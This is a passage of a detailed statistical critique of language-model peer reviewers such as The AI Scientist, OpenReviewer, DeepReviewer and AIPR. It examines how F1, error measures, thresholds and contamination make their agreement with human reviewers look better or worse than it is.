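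(The 11% and 42% follow from the error rates if ICLR had accepted about 37% of the 500 papers, which is the share that makes the published accuracies and error rates consistent. Lu and colleagues list an accuracy of 59% for a program that rejects everything. That fits the conference as a whole, for which Paper Copilot's *Venue Summary* lists 1,095 acceptances and 1,582 rejections. In the sample it would have been about 63%.)

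The 2024 paper's best results come from two versions of its reviewer. The 70% accuracy, which Lu and colleagues compare with 73% for humans, comes from GPT-4o's own verdicts, which rejected 76% of the accepted papers. The F1 of 0.57, which they call "superhuman", comes from the version with the threshold. That version's accuracy was 66%, about three points better than rejecting every paper.

Lu and colleagues describe no separate set of papers for choosing the score thresholds, so they may have chosen them on the papers they tested on. The threshold of 6 for GPT-4o has some independent justification, since the form's "weak accept" begins there and, they add, it is roughly the average score of an accepted paper. For Claude, their only explanation is that they had to use a threshold of 8 to get calibrated results, which suggests that they had looked at the results first. Any resulting bias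 is probably small, because there are only ten whole-number scores to choose from and 500 papers to test them on. But they also compared the models, the self-revision and the example review on ICLR 2022 papers, and the best performer in several such comparisons usually looks a little better than it is. The 0.04 margin of error on the balanced accuracy of 0.65 does not allow for this.

The published AUC values add no information to the balanced accuracy. An AUC calculated from review scores doesn't depend on the acceptance threshold, but the 2024 values change with it, from 0.60 to 0.65 for GPT-4o and from 0.52 to 0.59 for Claude. They also equal the balanced accuracy for every model, as happens when the AUC is calculated from accept and reject decisions instead of scores. The 2026 values equal the balanced accuracy too, up to rounding. So neither paper reports how well the reviewer's scores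 rank papers, although its developers use the scores to rank versions of The AI Scientist.

### What one added instruction did in 2026

The 2026 version has no score threshold. Its final decision is whatever the model writes when it acts as area chair, so the wording of the prompt has to do the calibrating. Yamada and colleagues tested how much the wording matters by adding an instruction to accept when uncertain, or one to reject when uncertain:

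| Setup | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, basic prompt | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| with "accept when uncertain" | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| with "reject when uncertain" | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini, basic prompt, five merged reviews | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
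| GPT-4.1 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.43 |

Changing the prompt by one instruction moved the false positive rate from 0.45 to either 0.88 or 0.18, with the same papers and model. Reporting that the reviewer accepted a paper therefore means little without the prompt, and a system's developers can make its papers pass or fail by adding a few words. Yamada and colleagues had to adjust the prompt to get a verdict by the lower standards of a workshop.

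The AI Scientist paper concluded that neither instruction meaningfully improved the reviewer. That is fair for balanced accuracy, which "reject when uncertain" raised only from 0.72 to 0.73. But the reviewer given that instruction made errors much more like a human committee's. Its false positive rate was 0.18, close to the committee's 0.17, and it rejected 41% of accepted papers, compared with the committee's 52%. The final reviewer uses the basic prompt, and its false positive rate is more than twice the committee's. Accepting bad papers is arguably the worse mistake for a program meant to grade machine-written ones.

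The comparison between models has a similar weakness. With the basic prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would accept about 82% of the papers, o4-mini 59%, GPT-4.1 22% and GPT-4o 6%, while ICLR accepted 35%. In 2024 each model had its own threshold, but this comparison uses the models' own verdicts. Part of o4-mini's lead may come from its acceptance rate being nearer the middle. A threshold raised GPT-4o's balanced accuracy by five points in 2024, and one might have helped GPT-4.1 too.

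Most of these differences are also small compared with the margins of error, which are about ±0.1. Yamada and colleagues chose the version that merged five reviews because it had the highest balanced accuracy, 0.77. The same setup scored 0.69 in the main test. Such a drop is common when researchers pick the best of a dozen variants on a noisy measure and then measure it again.

### The main result

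The main test has 1,000 papers from 2017–2024, which o4-mini may have seen in training, and a set from 2025, which it can't have seen. The rows for trivial programs and for the share marked "accept" are worth reading alongside the published figures:

| | Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | Automated reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | Automated reviewer, ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers the conference accepted | 27% | 35% | 44% |
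| Papers the reviewer marked "accept" | 26% | 58% | 66% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| False positive rate | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| False negative rate | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy of rejecting everything | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| F1 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| F1 of accepting everything | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

On the 2025 papers, the automated reviewer had a false positive rate of 0.52 and a false negative rate of 0.17, while the human committee had the reverse, 0.17 and 0.52. Their balanced accuracy is the same because it counts both kinds of error equally. If the underlying judgments of quality are normally distributed, with equal spread for accepted and rejected papers, then both pairs of error rates lie on the same ROC curve. In that case, the model separates good papers from bad ones about as well as the committee does, but with a lower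 bar for acceptance.

A reviewer also has to apply the conference's threshold for acceptance. The ICLR committee accepted about as many papers as the conference could take. The automated reviewer would have accepted two thirds of the 2025 papers, 50% more than ICLR did, and ICLR rejected 44% of the papers it would have accepted. The reviewer used default settings, and a stricter instruction would probably have brought its numbers closer to the conference's, but nobody has published a test of this on the 2025 papers.

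Lu and colleagues also support the match with significance tests. For one test, they cut each set to equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, which makes ordinary accuracy equal to balanced accuracy. People scored 0.663 and the automated reviewer 0.660 on the 2025 papers, with a p-value of 0.92. A high p-value means that the test detected no difference, but it doesn't show that there is none. With 412 human decisions and 876 automated ones, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.055, so the automated reviewer could be about five points better or worse than the committee.

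According to the paper's disclosures, six of the eight authors work for or advise Sakana AI, so this is a company's test of its own product. They did publish the code and include the reviewer's prompts in the supplement.

### Why the F1 comparison misleads

The other significance test compares F1 scores. On the 2025 papers, the automated reviewer scored 0.67 and human reviewers scored 0.49 (p < 0.001), but most of the difference comes from the acceptance rates.

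Suppose a conference accepts a share a of its papers and a program marks every paper "accept". The program's recall is 1, because it misses nothing, and its precision is a. Its F1 is therefore

2 × a × 1 / (a + 1) = 2a / (1 + a).

A program that accepts every paper without reading it has an F1 of 2a / (1 + a), where a is the share of accepted papers in the set. This is 0.88 / 1.44 = 0.61 for the ICLR 2025 papers, where a = 0.44, but only 0.42 for the NeurIPS 2021 papers, where a = 0.27. The program's F1 on ICLR 2025 is therefore higher than the 0.49 an expert committee got on NeurIPS 2021. In the published results, even random decisions had an F1 of 0.48 on the 2025 papers.

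Keeping each reviewer's error rates fixed and changing the acceptance rate makes the two comparable. This assumes the error rates would stay the same at another conference, which is not exactly true.

| | F1 if 27% of papers are accepted | F1 if 44% of papers are accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Human committee | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Automated reviewer (2025 error rates) | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Accepting everything | 0.42 | 0.61 |

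At the NeurIPS rate, the automated reviewer's lead over the committee shrinks from 0.18 to 0.02. At the ICLR rate it is still 0.10, but the committee also scores lower than the program that accepts every paper. Leniency raises F1 when many papers deserve acceptance, and the automated reviewer is lenient. The difference between 0.67 and 0.49 is statistically significant, but for these reasons it isn't evidence of better judgment.

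The 2024 version's "superhuman" F1 score of 0.57 is only slightly above the 0.54 that a reviewer would get by accepting every paper, given that 37% were accepted. Uncalibrated Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted nearly everything and still got a "superhuman" 0.55. Calibration made it a better reviewer but lowered its F1 to 0.45.

### Is the human figure a fair comparison?

All the human figures come from the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, and no person reviewed the ICLR papers a second time for the comparison. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the two conferences had different submissions, so the comparison "is not exact". They write that no better one was possible, because only ICLR releases all its decisions and only NeurIPS has repeated its reviewing in recent years. In the supplement they add that the difference between the papers could explain the higher F1. They are less careful in the main text,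 where they call the NeurIPS papers a "comparable set" and conclude that the reviewer can replicate people's collective judgment "with high fidelity".

The mismatch partly helps the automated reviewer and partly hurts it. The human figure describes a whole committee rather than a single reviewer, so matching it from the paper's text alone is a better result than "on par with human reviewers" suggests. ICLR's decisions also depended on replies and revisions that o4-mini could not see.

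Balanced accuracy also depends on how easy the papers are to tell apart, so any reviewer would score high on a set with many hopeless papers and many excellent ones. Authors often withdraw weak papers after bad reviews, and leaving those papers out of a test set removes easy rejections. At ICLR 2022, according to Paper Copilot, authors withdrew 779 papers with an average score of 4.07, while the rejected papers averaged 4.68. The 2025 test set seems to leave withdrawn papers out, because 44% of its papers were accepted, compared with 32% of all ICLR 2025 submissions. The human baseline also leaves them out, but they made up only 13% of the papers at its conference, compared with 23% at ICLR 2022. The automated reviewer's test set therefore probably lost more easy rejections, which would make its task somewhat harder than the committee's.

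The remaining papers may also vary more in quality in one set than in the other, but nobody has measured this spread for both sets on the same scale. For these reasons, a difference of a few points in balanced accuracy between the two conferences would mean little, whichever was higher.

### Could the model have known the answers?

ICLR 2022 took place before OpenAI trained GPT-4o, so the 2024 reviewer's training data may have included the test papers, their reviews and their decisions. When Lu and colleagues gave models the openings of old reviews, the models came nowhere near continuing them word for word. That rules out word-for-word memorization of the reviews, but a model could still have learned that a paper was well regarded from later papers that cite it.

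The 2024 test had a more concrete flaw, which Lu and colleagues report themselves. They had the original submissions of rejected papers, but only the final versions of accepted papers were available on OpenReview. Authors write the final version after the reviews, and it often contains the extra experiments and clearer explanations that reviewers asked for. It also carries the authors' names and, in ICLR's template, a header that marks the paper as published. GPT-4o evidently did not rely on the header, because it would then have made hardly any mistakes. But some of its apparent skill may have been the ability to tell revised papers from unrevised ones.

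The 2026 test addresses possible memorization much better, by comparing the reviewer's accuracy on papers from before and after o4-mini's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. Balanced accuracy was 0.69 for the earlier papers and 0.66 for the later ones. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that contamination may exist but has at most a minimal effect.

The drop from 0.691 to 0.660 on the balanced samples is small enough to be chance (p ≈ 0.19), though the test can't exclude a true drop of seven or eight points. The two sets also differ in ways unrelated to what the model could remember. Arbuzov and colleagues found that ICLR submissions became more alike between 2023 and 2025, which would make the 2025 papers harder for any reviewer to sort. It is safest to use 0.66 rather than 0.69, because the lower figure doesn't depend on whether memory caused the drop.

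### The claim that the model agrees better than people do

In the 2024 paper, Lu and colleagues also used scores, rather than decisions, to argue for the reviewer. They drew pairs of human reviewers at random for each of the 500 papers and found that their scores correlated at 0.14. GPT-4o's score correlated at 0.18 with the average of all the human reviewers. They concluded that the model agrees with the average reviewer more closely than individual reviewers agree with each other.

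The sentence is true, but it compares two different things. The human reviewer had to match one other person's score, while the model had to match a less noisy average. By the formula for one more reviewer in the previous section, a person whose scores correlate at 0.14 with any single colleague's would correlate with the average of three colleagues at

0.14 × √3 / √(1 + 2 × 0.14) = 0.21,

and with the average of four at 0.23. Against the same target, an ordinary human reviewer would therefore be expected to do better than GPT-4o. One can also convert in the other direction. A model that correlates at 0.18 with an average of three or four people would correlate with a single one of them at only 0.11 or 0.12, which is less than 0.14.

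With 500 papers, the margin of error on each correlation is about 0.09, so these gaps are too small to show whether GPT-4o was better or worse than a typical reviewer. The 0.14 correlation between two human reviewers is also surprisingly low for final scores, which correlated at 0.33 in 2025. If the true value for 2022 was close to that, a human reviewer would correlate with the average of four others at close to 0.47, and GPT-4o's 0.18 would be a poor result.

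Comparing scores in this way has an advantage over comparing decisions, though, because it doesn't require a second conference. Lu and colleagues could have left one reviewer out of each paper's average and measured how well that reviewer and the model each predicted the average of the remaining scores. This would also have avoided the different acceptance rates and the problem with F1. The published validation of the 2026 reviewer relies on six measures of accept and reject decisions, so it lacks this comparison for o4-mini.

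## What does training or fitting a reviewer on past reviews add?

The AI Scientist's reviewer uses little from past reviewing beyond a review form, a prompt and, in the 2024 version, a score threshold. Other developers use much more of the public record by training models on the text of reviews, fitting weights to old scores, or having a language model turn reviews into guidelines. The general-purpose models in the *OpenReviewer* test scored papers 1.5 to 2.7 points higher than human reviewers did, and training brings scores down to the human level. It is harder to say whether training also helps a model tell good papers from bad ones, because a model can do better on the usual error measures by staying close to the average score.

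### Learning to write reviews

The most direct method is to have a model imitate reviews word by word. The developers of *OpenReviewer* collected 141,000 reviews of 36,000 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS since 2022. They dropped reviews of extreme length and those whose reviewers were less than confident, which left 79,000. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on the papers and their reviews. At each point in a review, the model gives a probability to every possible next word, and training minimises

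−Σ log p(wₜ | paper, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

where wₜ is the t-th word of the real review. The scores are part of this text, so the model learns them in the same way as the comments. Its output is a complete review in the conference's format.

CycleReviewer has the same training target but imitates a whole review panel. In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained this 123-billion-parameter model on 4,189 ICLR 2024 papers and their reviews, and used it to reward a second model that writes papers. For each paper, CycleReviewer writes several reviews, from the harshest to the most favourable, and then a senior reviewer's decision. Its final score is the average of the simulated reviewers' scores.

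Real reviews rarely record how the reviewer reached a verdict. For DeepReviewer, Zhu, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *DeepReview*, had other language models write the missing steps for 13,378 papers from ICLR 2024 and 2025:

1. One model asks three questions about the paper's novelty, a search finds about 60 related papers, and another model writes a report from the ten most relevant.
2. A model rewrites the real reviews as concrete suggestions, using the authors' replies.
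3. A model looks in the paper for evidence for each criticism, and another writes a new meta-review.

Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, then learned to produce these steps followed by the review and scores. The models that wrote the steps already had the real reviews, so DeepReviewer learned from arguments written to fit a known verdict, which may differ from the reviewers' actual reasons. The steps also improve the scores only slightly. Writing all of them raises the Spearman correlation with human ratings (the correlation between the two rankings) from 0.326 to 0.355, but takes about 14,500 tokens instead of 3,000.

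### Why imitation favours common complaints

Suppose 40% of reviewers of a certain kind of paper would complain about missing comparisons, and 10% would find an error in a proof. A model minimises the sum above by giving the two complaints probabilities of 40% and 10%, so training keeps the rarer one. But a program that always picks the most probable next word, as OpenReviewer did in its test, will write about the missing comparisons and leave out the error.

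For a model trained on past reviews, learning to point out an error in a proof is much harder than learning to complain about a paper's comparisons. To predict that a reviewer will point out the error, the model has to follow the proof, and this improves its predictions for only a few words in a few reviews. It can learn the complaint about comparisons from thousands of reviews without understanding any of the papers.

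In *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on official ICLR reviews and had it review a paper on video generation. The model listed four weaknesses: the method was a straightforward extension of earlier work, comparisons with recent methods were missing, and the paper discussed neither its limitations nor its applications in detail. The first two criticisms named particular methods, but the last two would fit almost any paper.

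Training on model-written reviews makes the problem worse. Ho and colleagues trained one copy further on official ICLR 2024 reviews and another on reviews that their own model had written for the same year. The copy trained on generated reviews gave fewer 3s (11.2% of papers, compared with 20.1% for the other copy) and more 6s. Its reviews of the same paper were about 11% more alike. For the video paper, it wrote three times that the results were "not convincing enough". But it matched official scores exactly 72.5% of the time, compared with 74.6% for the other copy, so a test of score agreement would hardly have revealed the difference. This matters for future training data because about a fifth of the ICLR 2026 reviews appear to be fully AI-generated.

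Training on past reviews does produce text that resembles human reviews. *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of reviewing behaviour, found that OpenReviewer closely matched human reviews in readability and variety of vocabulary, while GPT-5 wrote reviews 2.7 times as long as people's. But many tests of review quality also measure resemblance to human reviews. OpenReviewer's developers asked GPT-4o which of two reviews was closer to the human ones, including the scores, and OpenReviewer won 60% to 76% of its comparisons with other models. A model that scored papers more generously than people do would lose many of these comparisons on its scores alone. DeepReviewer won 88% of its comparisons with an AI Scientist-style reviewer running on OpenAI's o1, but the judge was a Gemini model that had also generated part of DeepReviewer's training data.

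### Why guessing the average lowers the error

Take five invented papers and a reviewer whose scores correlate at 0.4 with the human averages:

| Paper | Human average | Reviewer's score | Always 5 | Reviewer's score, pulled towards 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 5 | 5.4 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.2 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.6 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| E | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5.8 |
| Mean squared error | | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.68 |

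The reviewer badly overrates paper A but puts the other four in the right order. Always answering 5 would still give a lower error than the reviewer's scores. The last column keeps 40% of each score's distance from 5, which gives the lowest squared error possible by rescaling these scores. The ranking is unchanged, so the reviewer is no better at judging papers. The reviewer is also now useless with the old threshold of 6, because no paper reaches it, not even E.

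The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average score for a paper, given the information the model has about it. The less information it has, the closer this prediction is to the average for all papers. If half of the reviewers would give a paper an 8 and the other half a 3, the best prediction by this measure is 5.5, a score none of them would give. The median score minimizes expected absolute error, and the most common score maximizes the chance of an exact match.

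OpenReviewer's developers tested it on 400 papers from NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2025. Its average error was 0.96 points, compared with 2.34 for GPT-4o. The published averages and standard deviations also allow a rough estimate of how much of each error is just a constant offset, and of how well the scores correlate with the human averages:

| | Average score | Average error | Mean squared error | The same without the offset | Implied correlation |
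|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 8.1 | 2.95 | 10.1 | 2.8 | about 0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 7.7 | 2.34 | 6.8 | 1.6 | about 0.3 |
| OpenReviewer | 5.4 | 0.96 | 1.6 | 1.6 | about 0.4 |
| Always 5.4 | 5.4 | 0.96 | 1.4 | 1.4 | none |

(The last row assumes that the human averages are normally distributed with the published standard deviation of 1.2, which makes the average error 1.2 × √(2/π) = 0.96.)

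A program that gives every paper a 5.4 therefore does as well as OpenReviewer on average error and slightly better on squared error. Subtracting 2.3 points from all of GPT-4o's scores would remove most of its disadvantage. Still, the implied correlations suggest that training improved Llama's ranking of the papers as well as the level of its scores. Because the published figures are rounded, Llama's correlation before training could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.35, and OpenReviewer's from about 0.3 to 0.45.

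OpenReviewer's score also matched at least one human reviewer's on 55.5% of the papers, compared with 23.8% for GPT-4o. A reviewer that always gave the same score could also do well on this measure. If a third of all scores were 6s and four reviewers scored each paper independently, always answering 6 would match at least one of them on 1 − (2/3)⁴ ≈ 80% of papers. The real figure would be lower, because reviewers partly agree and NeurIPS reviewers use more of the scale.

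Weng and colleagues compared CycleReviewer's score and one human reviewer's score with the average score from each test paper's other reviewers. Across 782 papers, the mean squared error was 1.43 for CycleReviewer and 2.34 for the human reviewer, and the average error was 0.92 and 1.16. CycleReviewer's errors were therefore 39% and 21% lower, although the text of their paper gives 48.77% and 26.89%.

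A constant guess would also beat the human reviewer on this test. As before, let B be the variance in quality between papers and W the variance among reviewers of the same paper. The human reviewer's squared error against the average of k other reviewers is W + W/k, and a constant guess at the overall average has a squared error of B + W/k. The constant guess therefore has the smaller error whenever B is smaller than W, which is when two reviewers' scores correlate at less than 0.5. At the ICLR 2025 correlation of 0.33, a constant guess would have a squared error of about 1.5 on CycleReviewer's test, close to CycleReviewer's own 1.43.

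CycleReviewer's decisions are better evidence that it learned something about the papers. They matched the conference's decisions on 74.2% of papers, compared with 52.6% for GPT-4o, which gave practically every paper the same verdict. Individual human reviewers matched them on 75.4%, helped by their own influence on the conference's decisions.

Zhu and colleagues' results for DeepReviewer look weaker beside trivial programs:

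| | ICLR 2024 (652 papers) | ICLR 2025 (634 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 1.31 | 1.34 |
| Spearman correlation with human ratings | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Decision accuracy | 64.1% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy of rejecting everything | 56.3% | 68.9% |

The DeepReviewer paper emphasises that its model cut squared error by 44.8% relative to a 70-billion-parameter version of CycleReviewer. The Spearman correlation on the same 2025 papers rose from 0.27 to 0.40, which is better evidence of improvement because it depends only on the ranking.

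### Fitting only the final score

Developers can also leave the language model unchanged and fit a formula to its answers. Jiang and Ng describe in *Tech Overview* how they did this for paperreview.ai, a free reviewing service from Stanford. The system searches arXiv, a preprint site, for related work, summarises the most relevant papers and then writes a review. It also rates the paper on originality, importance of the question, support for the claims, soundness of the experiments, clarity, value to the community and placement relative to earlier work. The overall score is a weighted sum of these seven ratings plus a constant.

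Jiang and Ng chose the weights and the constant by linear regression on 150 ICLR 2025 submissions. Linear regression minimises squared error, so it pulls scores towards the mean, as in the invented example. On another 147 submissions, the AI score had a Spearman correlation of 0.42 with one human reviewer's score, compared with 0.41 between two human reviewers' scores. This comparison is fairer than most because both figures are correlations with a single human score. With so few papers, though, the margin of error is about 0.14 either way.

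The AI score predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.84 for one human score, though Jiang and Ng note that the human score had contributed to the decision. They don't compare the fitted formula with a plain average of the seven ratings, so it isn't clear how much the regression helped. The overview doesn't list the weights, so a reader can't tell whether the score depends mainly on, say, importance or clarity.

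### Giving the model reviewers' criteria

*ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) prompts an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with ICLR's reviewer guide and a set of personas, such as a "theorist" focused on formal rigour and an "empiricist" focused on experiments. It does not train the model or fit a formula. Each persona writes a review and recommends a decision. Another copy of the model replies on the authors' behalf, and a "metareviewer" checks the reviewers' claims against the paper and makes the final decision.

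The metareviewer with all personas matched 81.8% of the decisions on 1,963 ICLR 2025 papers, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer. The human reviewers again had an advantage because they had influenced the decisions. The choice of papers also made the task easier for both the metareviewer and the humans. Sahu and colleagues included all 593 orals and spotlights but only 300 posters, so the strongest papers made up 66% of the accepted papers in their sample, compared with 16% at the conference.

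A majority vote of all personas reached 75.1% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for the theorist alone and 67.6% for the empiricist alone. A "critical" persona got 53.6% and a "permissive" one 46.8%, about the same as rejecting every paper (54.5%) or accepting every paper (45.5%). Accuracy also depended heavily on which personas were combined. The metareviewer reached only 61.2% with the three best personas and the default one.

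ICLR's instructions did not consistently help. Sahu and colleagues write that removing them lowers F1, but in their results it did so only for the theorist. Removing them raised the empiricist's F1 from 64.8 to 69.1 and the "pedagogical" persona's from 70.5 to 75.5. The simulated authors' replies did more harm. After reading them, the personas accepted many more of the rejected papers, perhaps because the model tends to defer to authors.

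Guidelines can also come from the reviews themselves. Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, rated 28,028 ICLR 2024 reviews on length, timing, use of references and consistency. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 good reviews and asked it for a checklist of what reviewers look for, then did the same with 30 middling and 30 bad ones. Three open models used the checklists to score 1,500 papers from the same conference. The numbers below are root mean squared errors, in points on a ten-point scale:

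| Instructions | Qwen3-30B-A3B | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.06 | 3.86 | 3.58 |
| Checklist from good reviews | 3.22 | 3.13 | 3.48 |
| Checklist from bad reviews | 3.14 | 3.06 | 3.69 |
| Checklist from good reviews, as a points system | 4.42 | 4.26 | 4.57 |
| Official NeurIPS guidelines | 2.07 | 2.72 | 2.51 |
| NeurIPS guidelines, rewritten as instructions | 3.08 | 3.18 | 3.32 |

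Whether the checklist came from good or bad reviews made little difference, probably because both kinds contain the same common complaints. All the checklists cover incremental contributions, missing strong baselines and unclear writing. Reviewers often mention these points, but the checklists don't indicate how much each should count in a particular case.

The problem is clearest in the points system, which adds a point for each of ten strengths and subtracts one for each of ten flaws, so providing source code can make up for weak baselines. Some questions are also reversed. Under "bad paper", the checklist from good reviews asks whether the results support the main claims, so a model that followed the rules literally would deduct a point for "yes". Reversed questions can't fully explain the poor results, because the checklist from bad reviews has none and did about as badly when used as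 a points system.

The official NeurIPS guidelines gave the lowest errors. But when ChatGPT rewrote them as instructions with much the same criteria, Qwen3-30B-A3B's error rose from 2.07 to 3.08. The original wording may have led the models to give lower scores without improving their judgment, and root mean squared error can't distinguish the two. If the human averages vary as much as those in OpenReviewer's test, a constant guess would have an error of only about 1.2.

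### A reviewer without any fitting

AIPR is a commercial reviewing service whose developers did not train it on reviews or decisions. In *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), Georgantas, who founded the company, describes a test for which he fixed the hypotheses and the scoring system in advance. The system gives OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a rubric of about 2,200 words and asks for five ratings from 0 to 100, which it combines as

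(4 × novelty + 2 × rigour + 4 × applicability + 1 × clarity + 0.5 × citations) / 11.5.

Georgantas had set these weights earlier, using other manuscripts and no ICLR submissions.

AIPR's main test used the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini on 300 submissions to ICLR 2026: 150 rejected papers, 100 posters and 50 orals. The AUC was 0.82, and the Spearman correlation with the average human rating was 0.52. These are higher than the results for paperreview.ai and DeepReviewer, but AIPR uses a newer model, and a third of its accepted papers were orals, which are easier to tell from rejected ones. The results show that a current model can rank papers fairly well without fitting, but because of these differences they don't show that fitting is useless.

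Even the long rubric may add little to the ranking. On 100 of the papers, the full system with GPT-5.4 had an AUC of 0.87, while a one-paragraph prompt asking for a score had 0.80, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The rubric did make the scores steadier. When Georgantas repeated the scoring on ten papers, scores typically varied by 0.7 points with the full system and 2.8 with the short prompt. Novelty has one of the two largest weights, but it was the worst of the four usable ratings at separating accepted papers from rejected ones (a technical fault had spoiled the citation rating). A regression on ICLR decisions might well have given it less weight.

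AIPR would need past decisions to set its threshold. Georgantas preregistered a cutoff of 60, but the full system scored nearly every paper above that, and its balanced accuracy at the cutoff was 51%, barely above chance. The short prompt, whose scores were more spread out, got 72%. In this sample, the acceptance bar was at roughly 70 on the full system's scale, which Georgantas could see only by comparing its scores with the conference's decisions.

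GPT-5.4's training data ends in August 2025, before ICLR released its 2026 decisions, so the model can't have memorised them. But it may well have seen many thousands of earlier ICLR reviews, since they are public. AIPR's developers didn't fit it to those reviews, but GPT-5.4 could still have picked up ICLR's reviewing habits from them.

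## How closely do newer models agree with human scores and decisions?

The strongest models of 2025 and 2026 rank conference papers about as well as one more human reviewer would, and some appear to do better. Their absolute scores are much less reliable. Some models give almost every paper a high score, others rarely recommend acceptance, and an update can turn a lenient model into a harsh one.

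### Ranking papers

*PRAIB* tested how well a model fits into a panel of human reviewers. It used 1,000 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, 100 per conference for each year from 2021 to 2025, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the disagreement between scores for the same paper and Dₑ is the disagreement one would expect if the same scores were dealt out at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The human panels had an α of 0.34 at ICLR and 0.24 at NeurIPS. Adding GPT-5 as an extra reviewer raised these to 0.36 and 0.26. Adding DeepSeek-V3 lowered them to 0.14 and 0.12.

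These figures understate the differences between models because most pairs of scores in an enlarged panel are still from two human reviewers. Four reviewers make six pairs, and adding a model creates four more. For the panel's overall agreement to rise from 0.34 to 0.36, GPT-5 must have agreed with individual ICLR reviewers at about 0.39. This is slightly higher than the reviewers' agreement with each other, even though they had read each other's reviews and GPT-5 had only the paper.

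GPT-5's training data may have included some of the older papers, though. GPT-5's effect on ICLR panels was between +0.017 and +0.027 for 2021 to 2023, but only +0.004 for 2025. The benchmark also used the versions of papers now on OpenReview, which authors may have revised in response to the reviews.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) avoided the second problem by collecting 50 random ICLR 2026 submissions in the form reviewers saw. GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.62 with the average human score. Reviewers agreed only weakly that year (0.18), so the expected correlation is just 0.29 for one more human reviewer, 0.47 for a second panel of four, and 0.68 for a perfect predictor of the reviewers' shared opinion. With 50 papers, GPT-5's true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.41 to 0.77, but even the low end is above 0.29. Two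 open models did far worse on the same papers, with correlations of −0.01 for Llama 4 Scout and 0.13 for Qwen3-VL.

In a trial with 60 papers, Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 between AI scores and single human scores, which they describe as weak. The human reviewers of those papers correlated with each other at only 0.14. The 0.15 combines the results of two models, GPT-5.1 at 0.26 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.12. Fichtl and colleagues' 0.62 for GPT-5 would be about 0.39 if converted to a correlation with single human scores. With only 60 papers in the trial, the difference between 0.26 and 0.39 could easily be chance.

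The best test of late-2026 models is *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026). Guo ran twenty models on ICLR 2027 submissions in November 2026, after the first human reviews were out but before any decisions had been made, so no model could have learned them. For each paper, Guo picked one of the three reviewers at random and measured how well that person's score predicted the average of the other two scores. The models predicted the same average by estimating the paper's percentile among all submissions. Neither the reviewer nor the model contributed to that average, so this comparison is much fairer than those in the AI Scientist papers.

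| Test | Model | Papers | Target | Model's correlation | One human reviewer's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fichtl and colleagues | GPT-5 | 50, ICLR 2026 | average of about four reviewers | 0.62 | 0.29 (calculated) |
| Baumann and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 60, ICLR 2026 | one reviewer | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Baumann and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60, ICLR 2026 | one reviewer | 0.12 | 0.14 |
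| Guo | Claude Opus 5.5 | 99, ICLR 2027 | average of two reviewers | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Guo | GPT-6 Astra | 119, ICLR 2027 | average of two reviewers | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Guo | GPT-6.1 Sol | 119, ICLR 2027 | average of two reviewers | 0.31 | 0.14 |

The models' leads in Guo's test are about 0.2, with margins of error just as large, so each interval barely includes zero. The leads stayed the same size when Guo converted the percentiles to the four rating levels that people use, so they don't come from the finer scale of percentiles. On a separate sample of 24 papers, 16 of the 20 models did better than the human reviewer.

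Newer models have little room to improve on this measure. Across all 36,464 ICLR 2027 submissions with three reviews, one reviewer's score correlated at 0.20 with the average of the other two. That implies a correlation of about 0.15 between two reviewers, so even a perfect predictor of reviewers' shared opinion would correlate with that average at only about 0.51. A future model that scored 0.5 could be far better than Claude Opus 5.5 at judging research, and this test would not show it.

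*Review Arcade* seems less encouraging, though its results are weak evidence about whether models can rank papers. Hatzel and colleagues ran six models with five prompts each on 984 computational linguistics papers. The open model GPT-OSS-120B, with its best prompt, had the lowest average error, 0.65 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for always answering 2.5. Averaged over the prompts, every model did worse than this constant guess. (If accepted and rejected papers count equally, the guess's error falls to 0.64.) A model can get a small error mostly by keeping its scores close to the average, even if it ranks papers badly.

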